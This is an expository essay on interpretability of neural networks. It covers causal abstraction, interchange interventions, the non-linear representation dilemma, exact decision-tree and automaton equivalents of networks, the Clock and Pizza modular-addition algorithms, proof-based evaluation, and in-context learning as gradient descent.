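| none | 0.4 |
| B, in the program | −0.4 |
| a, in the network | 0 |
| b, in the network | 1.1 |
| a and b, in the network | 0.7 |

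Choosing other inputs would not help. ReLU never gives a negative number, so no swap of a or b between real inputs can make a + b negative, but the program returns a negative number whenever the two inputs have opposite signs. Swapping the distance below zero in the recipe gives 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, as in the network.

The difference matters to someone repairing the network. If the second unit breaks and always gives 0, the network outputs 0 for every negative input. Someone who thinks of the network as the branching program and takes the fault to mean that B is stuck at "true" will expect the network to output x instead.

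### Does an accurate enough tree become isomorphic?

Erasmus and colleagues claim that an arbitrarily accurate tree becomes isomorphic to the network. They base this on the idea that more accuracy gradually removes whatever understanding came from simplifying, leaving only the advantage of modelling nearly the same process in a different kind of model.

Researchers measure accuracy on outputs, so it can establish at most functional equivalence, not that the process is nearly the same. The branching program computes |x| with zero error but still fails the swap. Every finite tree with constant leaves has some error on |x|, so none reaches even functional equivalence.

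The claim also implies that every accurate way of computing |x| has the same structure, in which case "isomorphic" would mean only "accurate". Erasmus and colleagues list other universal approximators, including nearest-neighbour methods, which store examples and return the answer that belongs to the closest one. With enough stored examples, such a method approximates |x| as closely as anyone likes. If the network were isomorphic both to the tree and to the nearest-neighbour method, the tree and the nearest-neighbour method would be isomorphic to each other, because isomorphism is transitive.

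In Erasmus and colleagues' own account, the explanans for a network's output includes its weights and connections. A tree that gives the same outputs for the same inputs has nothing that corresponds to them. One could defend the claim by counting only inputs and outputs as parts, which makes functional equivalence an isomorphism between two tables of inputs and outputs, but this leaves out the weights and connections.

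Páez, by contrast, argues that surrogates are never isomorphic to their targets, because the two may be different types of algorithm and nothing guarantees that they use the same features. He places the relation between them entirely at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes, not the algorithm it uses.

Páez's point about features is sound when researchers fit a surrogate to outputs. The fitting does not reward a match between the surrogate's steps and the model's, so any match would be luck. The point about types of algorithm is weaker, because the recipe for |x| matches a neural network in its steps and effects even though it is not one itself. The argument shows that fitting outputs does not produce isomorphism, but it does not rule out isomorphic counterparts to opaque models.

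### Causal abstraction

An explanation that matched a large network part for part would have as many parts as the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover readable algorithms from inside networks, therefore look for a relation that lets the explanation be simpler than the network but still requires their effects to match. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose a general theory of this relation as a foundation for the field.

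In their theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that sets its value, usually from the values of other variables. Networks and algorithms are both causal models. The simplest intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value.

Let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one. A map τ translates complete states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

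τ(the state of L under i) = the state of H under ω(i)

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

If τ is one-to-one, Geiger and colleagues call the result a bijective translation. This is their closest counterpart to isomorphism, because the two models are equivalent descriptions at the same level of detail. For example, one could describe the network for |x| by p = a + b and q = a − b instead of a and b. These values determine a and b, since a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2.

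Constructive causal abstraction is looser. It can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of one variable. Suppose the network for |x| also outputs whether a + b is greater than 1/2. A simple algorithm computes m = |x| and outputs whether m is greater than 1/2. The units a and b together correspond to m. If we replace the values of a and b in the run on 0.4 with their values from the run on −0.7, the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm does when we replace m in the same way. The network and the algorithm agree after this replacement for every pair of inputs.

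The effects match, but the correspondence is not an isomorphism, because m = 0.7 corresponds both to a = 0.7 with b = 0 and to a = 0 with b = 0.7. Someone who understands the algorithm knows how the network reaches its decision, but not that it handles positive and negative numbers separately.

The swaps in these examples are called interchange interventions. To test an algorithm with them, a researcher does the following:

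1. Choose a variable in the algorithm and the part of the network that is supposed to hold it.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the algorithm on the source and record the variable's value. Then run it on the base with the recorded value in place of the variable's own.
4. Do the same in the network, using the activations (the values its units compute) in the chosen part.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

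The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree, and it needs a baseline. Suppose we test the branching program against the network for |x| with B matched to b, and positive and negative inputs are equally common. The outputs agree only when both inputs are positive, which is 25% of pairs. If we instead match B to a part of the network that does nothing, the outputs agree for 50% of pairs, because swapping B makes no difference when both inputs have the same sign.

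Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on them as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, a relaxed version of causal abstraction that Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern developed. Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy to measure how close an abstraction is to exact. They also treat the fidelity of LIME as a special case, in which the simpler model has only two variables, the input and the output. On this view, a surrogate with perfect fidelity is an exact abstraction that leaves out every step between input and output.

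*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all or nothing, although some interpretations capture a model better than others or explain only part of what it does. The objection holds for the exact definition. The approximate version answers it only in part, because an accuracy of 90% could mean that the algorithm fails on a random tenth of inputs or on every input of one kind.

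A related test, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis about which inputs are equivalent for a part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers replace that part's activations with those from a supposedly equivalent input and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. If the second unit of the network for |x| carried only the sign of x, the inputs −0.7 and −0.2 would be equivalent for it. But replacing its activation for −0.7, b = 0.7, with its activation for −0.2, b = 0.2, changes the output from 0.7 to 0.2, so the hypothesis is false.

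Removing parts is another common test, but it can mislead when a network has redundant pathways. If the network computed b twice and used the larger copy, removing either copy would change nothing. A researcher who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives redundancy as one reason it is often hard to show that a part is strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

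Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard that comes in degrees. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, over some distribution of inputs, its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. The branching program is behaviourally faithful to the network for |x|, but it has no values that match a and b.

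On its own, this definition checks the value at each step but not whether that value affects the output. Suppose a larger network computes a and b but also computes |x| separately, and its output uses only the separate result. An explanation that adds a and b would have the right value at every step, but replacing the value of b would change the explanation's output and not the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal, which should rule out this explanation. A full list of the network's own calculations would score perfectly on their measure, so the measure must be combined with a test of whether people can follow the explanation.

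### When a match is too easy to find

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman identified a general problem with purely structural knowledge. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics reveals little about the external world beyond its structure. Newman objected that any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure, because some relation among the members will always produce it.

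There must be some relation among a cup, a spoon and a plate that has the same structure as "older than" among three sisters. We can pair the objects with the sisters in any order and define the relation as holding between the cup and the spoon, the cup and the plate, and the spoon and the plate. The claim that such a relation exists therefore implies only that there are three objects. It would be more informative if it specified the relation, for instance that the cup is heavier than the spoon and the spoon heavier than the plate.

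Causal abstraction requires swaps in the network to have the right effects, but how much this rules out depends on what researchers may swap. Networks often spread one variable over many units, so researchers look for it with an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more coordinates and then use the inverse function to turn the result back into activations. If they may use any invertible function, the requirement doesn't solve Newman's problem.

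The network for |x| and the branching program show how this happens. Replace a and b with the coordinates

u = (a + b)/(a − b) and v = a − b

For any nonzero input x, v equals x, and u is 1 if x is positive and −1 if it is negative, so u can correspond to B. At 0, u is undefined. We recover the activations from the coordinates with a = v(u + 1)/2 and b = v(u − 1)/2. If we run the network on 0.4 but take u = −1 from the run on −0.7, then a = 0 and b = −0.4, and the output is −0.4, which is what the program returns. The outputs match exactly for every pair of nonzero inputs, even though the same network failed this test when we swapped its units directly.

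The match comes from the map, not the network. After the swap, the output is u × v, a multiplication the network never performs. The map also gives the second unit a value of −0.4, which ReLU cannot produce.

A linear map cannot create this match. After a linear swap, the output is a weighted sum of the base's activations and the source's. The program's output is the same whether the source is 0.5 or 0.9, so the weight on the source's a must be zero. The output is also the same for −0.5 and −0.9, so the weight on the source's b must be zero. The source would then have no effect, but in the program it can reverse the sign of the output.

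Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. Their theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, and it assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer;
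- in every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions hold closely enough in practice, though they acknowledge exceptions. For example, some language models have a bottleneck before the output that could make certain outputs unreachable.

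The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it. Constructing the map in the proof requires complete information about the network and its activations, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore tested whether researchers could learn such maps from data.

Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. One candidate algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the early layers well but the third layer much less well, which might suggest that the intermediate results are no longer available there. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%. A second algorithm, which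 copies the first item and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute the second algorithm's poor match to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

They also studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. If the sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then Kristi gives something away, the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second.

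Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all sizes. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect results throughout training. The results of linear maps improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

The theorem assumes that the network can perform the task, so the experiments on untrained models go beyond it. An untrained model has learned no algorithm for keeping track of who gives and who receives, so the map must have supplied that algorithm.

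Allowing only linear maps, as most researchers already do, is an imperfect remedy because it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways. Even linear maps carry some risk, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear maps may miss real structure, non-linear maps can introduce structure that isn't there, and no principle determines how complex a map should be. They recommend deciding case by case.

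Another of their results suggests a check that does not depend on how the network encodes information. They trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. If the map had matched the model's own variable for the giver's position, it should have worked for any names the model could handle. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and discount a high score if the copy scores just as high.

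Restricting the values that a swap may create is harder. Forbidding units from taking values they could never produce would exclude the map with u and v, because that map makes b negative. But requiring the whole layer to be in a state that some real input produces would be too strict. Swapping b in the ordinary way gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.7, which no input produces together, so this rule would exclude the swap that shows why the recipe matches the network and the branching program does not.

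### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even with simple maps, more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to enumerate the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

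One of the two strategies tested starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then interprets each of its units as a logic gate such as AND or OR. In the XOR network, 85 circuits worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0.5 count as true, the unit computes OR. If only those above 1.5 count as true, it computes AND. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these interpretations, but often not all.

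The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms in this example and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. So the tests could not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

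As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These networks are a weak test of the methods, because XOR has only four possible inputs and an explanation has few chances to fail. Large language models perform far more varied tasks, which should eliminate more explanations, but they also have far more parts that could contain one. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In a larger network that distinguished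 handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

The counts may overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they contain different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They exclude trivial variants, such as those that swap the labels 0 and 1, but some of the remaining explanations may still be translations of one another, like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which they use as a comparison. These forms describe a system with different quantities but give the same predictions, and in ordinary cases a standard mathematical transformation turns one into the other. Many physicists therefore regard them as two forms of one theory.

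Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation only for having one more unit. They suggest stricter causal requirements. An explanation should account for all of the network's states, and researchers should show that any component they leave out has no effect. In the XOR network, this would rule out any circuit that works on its own but does not drive the output when the whole network is running.

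They also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict and control a network, several explanations can serve it equally well. This is reasonable as long as the explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention. Otherwise, an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour has to know which one to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a single ideal explanation, expressed in terms of its learned internal structures. The XOR results do not refute this view, because there may be one correct explanation even if current tests cannot identify it.

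### Isomorphism and representation

Even if researchers found a single isomorphic explanation, isomorphism alone would not make it an explanation of the network. For example, a household budget might record how far spending is above the plan and how far it is below, and add the two numbers. This budget is isomorphic to the two-unit network for |x|, but nobody would say it represents the network.

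The philosopher Mauricio Suárez made this argument about scientific models in 2003, as part of a broader case against defining representation as isomorphism or similarity. He also pointed out that isomorphism runs in both directions and representation usually does not. A map represents a city, for example, but not the other way around. Defining representation as isomorphism also rules out inaccurate representations. A recipe for the network with one wrong step would not be isomorphic to the network, so under that definition it would not represent the network at all.

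Páez cites these objections to support his own view that a surrogate represents a model because someone uses it that way for some purpose. Suárez's later account is similar and requires that a model allow competent and informed people to draw inferences about its target.

These are good objections to isomorphism as a definition of representation, but interpretation does not need one. When a hospital offers an explanation of its network, the hospital's intention is what makes the explanation about that network. Isomorphism then determines which inferences about the network are safe. Someone who uses the branching program to represent the network for |x| can safely infer every output, but not what will happen if a unit breaks. The household budget would support both inferences if someone used it to represent the network.

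## Which neural networks have been matched to a familiar equivalent?

The recipe for |x| matches its network in outputs, steps and effects, but that network has only two units. Researchers have also matched larger networks to decision trees, finite automata, trigonometric formulas, learning algorithms and short programs. Some of these matches cover only the outputs, and some hold only for hand-built networks. Trained networks often have short equivalents that are only approximate, though, and their exact equivalents are often long.

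### ReLU networks as exact decision trees

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, each layer only multiplies and adds, so all the layers combine into one linear formula. In the network for |x|, that formula is x when the first unit is on and −x when the second is.

A network's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and off. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and that the network applies the same linear formula throughout the region. A ReLU network is therefore exactly equivalent to a list of regions with one formula each.

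Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, arranges the same information as a tree:

1. For each unit in the first layer, ask whether its weighted sum is positive, and branch on the answer.
2. On each branch, drop the units that are off and combine the remaining weights with those of the next layer.
3. Use the combined weights to write the next layer's questions as conditions on the original input.
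4. After the last hidden layer, put the resulting linear formula in the leaf.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree. Aytekin makes the broader claim that networks with any activation function have one. But a smooth activation function has infinitely many slopes, so the tree needs infinitely many branches, and Aytekin acknowledges that this may not be useful.

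In one of Aytekin's examples, a network with two hidden layers of two units each learned to compute x² from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by 0.3 instead of turning them into zero, but the method is the same. The full tree has 16 leaves. No input can reach most of them (nothing is below −1.16 but above 0.32, for instance), and removing those leaves only five:

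| Input | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is a complete account of the network's outputs. Aytekin notes that the boundaries are not symmetric around zero, so the network has not learned the symmetry of x², and that it becomes inaccurate for large inputs. At x = 10 it outputs about 32 instead of 100. The table also shows that the output is negative for x between about −0.12 and 0.21, which is within the training range, even though x² is never negative.

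### How many branches?

A network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N activation patterns. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use this exponential growth to store trees compactly. They train networks in which M units represent a tree with 2^M leaves, which would be too large to write out.

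However, most patterns may never occur. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in a plane, and the points produced only 266 of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns. In a network with ten hidden units that distinguished pictures of ankle boots from bags, 78 of 1,024 conceivable patterns occurred.

The number of patterns that can occur depends on how the units are arranged. For a single input, one hidden layer of 20 units can divide the line into at most 21 pieces, because each unit switches on or off at only one point. The same 20 units arranged in ten layers of two can divide the interval from −1 to 1 into 1,024 pieces. Each pair of units can compute the function 2|x| − 1, which maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, so each further layer doubles the number of pieces.

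Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, computes only the patterns that the training data produce and adds another when a new input requires it. Each formula is exact in its own region, but the list covers only the regions that some input has reached. In the worst case, every input has its own pattern, so the explanation is a separate formula for each input.

Even a short list of formulas can take a long time to read. Each image of a boot or bag has 784 pixels, so 78 formulas with one weight per pixel contain 61,152 weights, while the network has about 6,300. The formulas are easier to read when their weights are drawn as pictures, as with Frosst and Hinton's soft trees. The pictures highlighted the ankle and heel of the boots, but they were cluttered for the harder task of telling coats from pullovers. Chu and colleagues got clearer pictures by retraining the network with constraints on its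 weights, which barely changed its test accuracy (from 86.8% to 86.7%). However, the clearer pictures explain the retrained network rather than the original.

The exact formulas also avoid some of LIME's problems. On the images of coats and pullovers, LIME's local models gave outputs very different from the network's, including probabilities outside the range 0 to 1. OpenBox reproduced every output and gave about half the images exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour.

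An exact tree can match a network's outputs and its units' on and off states without matching their activations. For |x|, Aytekin's procedure produces the branching program that failed when we swapped unit activations. The program passes if we copy only the units' on and off states from one run to another. For example, if we run the network on 0.4 with the states from the run on −0.7, the second unit outputs its sum of −0.4, although a ReLU unit normally outputs 0 when its sum is negative. The network then outputs −0.4, as the program does when it takes the branch for −0.7.

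### Recurrent networks as finite automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads symbols one at a time, but it has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, an automaton with four states can accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s in which both digits occur an even number of times. Its states record whether the count of each digit so far is even or odd.

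In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) looked for automata that accept the same strings as a trained network. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton from a teacher who can classify any string and can also check a proposed automaton, giving a counterexample if it is wrong. The network can classify strings, but it cannot check an automaton against infinitely many of them. Weiss and colleagues therefore built an approximate check:

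1. L* runs the network on chosen strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. A second, rough automaton treats whole regions of the network's state space as single states. At first there is just one region.
3. The procedure explores both automata together and looks for a string on which they disagree.
4. It runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the rough automaton is wrong, the procedure splits one of its regions in two.
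5. The procedure repeats these steps until the automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, because the network has classified it. But the two automata can agree and both differ from the network, so the procedure does not guarantee equivalence.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. It recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random languages with automata of five or ten states, and the method recovered the exact automaton behind the training data from 36 of them. An older method, which divides the state space into a fixed grid, often produced over 60,000 states for such networks without finishing.

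The extraction method's failures were at least as informative as its successes. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But this run did not produce a useful automaton. The last one had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

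Another network was trained on a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must all appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too made no errors in training or testing. After about ten seconds, L* proposed the automaton for exactly this language. This short explanation agreed with the network on all 22,000 strings. But 85 seconds later, the search showed that it described the task rather than the network, because the network accepted "aca11", which lacks four of the digits. After 400 seconds, the extracted automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on over 99.9% of sampled strings.

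Random testing would probably have missed such errors. Weiss and colleagues replaced their check with random strings for two networks trained on balanced parentheses. The resulting automata handled only two or three levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. With the original check, the automata handled eight levels and agreed on 99.98%. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so it could only approximate a network that had learned this language perfectly.

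When the extraction finishes, each region of the network's state space corresponds to one state of the automaton, so the two match in their internal states as well as their outputs. The correspondence is loose, however, because the procedure works out each region's transitions from a single point in it and never changes the network's state to test the effects.

### Modular addition by trigonometry

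Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different positions in the input, and a set of ordinary units then processes the result. This transformer had one layer with 512 units. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it got nearly all the others right.

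The algorithm treats each number as an angle. For some whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c with a third:

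cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

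Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that turn the 512 units' activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The sine or cosine of w(a + b) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the units' activity along each pattern. The formula for the scores explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

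They also intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made its predictions much worse, but removing any other frequency did not. They then replaced the activations of 433 units with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss, the penalty that training reduces, rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. When they removed the ten patterns from the units' activity, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

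Some replacements improved the network. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output reduced the loss by 70%. This is good evidence that the rest of the output did not help with the task, but it also shows that the algorithm does not describe the network exactly. The algorithm approximately matches the network's steps and effects as well as its outputs.

The algorithm also helped explain how the network learned. The network fitted its training examples early but failed on new pairs for thousands of rounds before its accuracy on them rose abruptly, a phenomenon known as grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had developed gradually between about rounds 1,400 and 9,400, which the outputs alone could not have shown. Accuracy on new pairs jumped afterwards, as the network shed the weights it had used to memorize examples.

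### A rival algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They use the name Clock for the algorithm described above. Some of their networks instead used the Pizza, an algorithm that takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

It is easiest to picture on a clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on.

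The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines, which the attention step makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which pairs of ReLU units compute exactly as in the network for |x|. The midpoint's direction is half the angle needed, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than about 0.17, doubles it. The two algorithms therefore give slightly different scores:

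Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, this distance is zero and the method fails. For example, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

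Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network with attention fixed at a constant value. When they removed all but one circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's outputs. The Clock formula explained about 75%, so a formula can explain most of the variance even when it describes the wrong algorithm. The network's accuracy was 33% overall and fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference.

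The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. Some networks may combine the two. Many others used neither, or at least did not arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the criterion for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of transformers with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the remaining networks for future study, so most of the networks they trained for this very simple task still had no familiar equivalent.

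*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these varied solutions are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results. An explanation that says only that the network represents numbers as waves of several frequencies and adds up their scores fits both the Clock and the Pizza, but adding how the network combines a and b makes it fit only one of them. The more abstract explanation covers more networks, but it does not predict which pairs of numbers the network handles poorly.

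*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometry in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. In this version of the task, images represent the numbers. The model encodes the images as periodic features and combines these features using the same identities. The analysis covers the simplest setting, in which each number always has the same image.

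### Testing an explanation by proof

The percentage of variance explained doesn't settle how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test, using the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the true one.

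Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network, but the proof may be very long. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs. Suppose the explanation is that attention gives more weight to the larger of any two numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight. Checking the claim about attention takes only about 4,000 comparisons, one for each pair. If that claim is only roughly true, the proof has to allow for the exceptions, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

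Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and they graded how faithful an interpretation was by how tight the guarantee was. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for any causal explanation of a network, regardless of how researchers found the explanation, because the method measures accuracy and simplicity together.

The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation describes 100 quantities, each with an error of about 0.01, and the output is their sum. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the total error is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to cover the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign and add up to about 1. An explanation that is good in practice can therefore yield a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical cases instead. They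 also report that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the one-layer, attention-only networks they studied.

A successful proof shows that the regularities it relies on are in the weights. But the guarantee is about accuracy, so it does not test claims about the network that the proof never uses.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the model internally runs gradient descent, a familiar training procedure that repeatedly moves a model's weights a small distance in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

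Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, set out an exact equivalence for a simple case. Suppose the prompt contains inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ, and the task is to fit a linear model with weights w that start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of η, gives

w = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

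w · x = η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

A linear attention layer compares a query with a key at each position, multiplies each result by a value, and adds up the products. If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ, and the values are ηyᵢ, the layer computes the same sum.

For example, suppose the prompt pairs the input 1 with the answer 2 and the input 2 with the answer 4, and the step size is 0.1. One step of gradient descent changes the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. Attention reaches the same prediction by multiplying 3 by each input, which gives 3 and 6, and computing 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The correct answer is 6, and a second layer can take another step towards it by using the remaining errors, 1 and 2, to raise the prediction to 4.5.

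With hand-chosen weights, the transformer matches the procedure exactly, one layer per step. This doesn't show that trained transformers work the same way, but Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on regression problems like this one and found that they closely resembled the construction. Ordinary transformers differ from the construction because they use softmax attention, in which the attention weights on the examples are positive and add up to 1. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the account to softmax attention and classification, with gradient descent on a more flexible kind of model as the equivalent procedure.

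The formula can also be read as a sum of the known answers, each multiplied by how similar its input is to the new one. Someone who had never heard of gradient descent could understand the layer this way, as a comparison with stored examples. For a single layer, the two readings describe the same calculation, so neither is more correct.

Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to match to gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that earlier experiments trained transformers specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, and that the hand-chosen weights are unlike those of real models. They compared a pretrained model's answers after reading examples with its answers after gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods differed in how they responded to the order of the examples and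 in how they changed the model's output probabilities. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

The sum in the formula is the same in any order, so a model whose answers change when the examples are rearranged cannot be computing that sum alone. It could still be doing something like gradient descent on one example at a time, where order affects the result. Sensitivity to order is therefore stronger evidence against the simple construction than against the idea in general.

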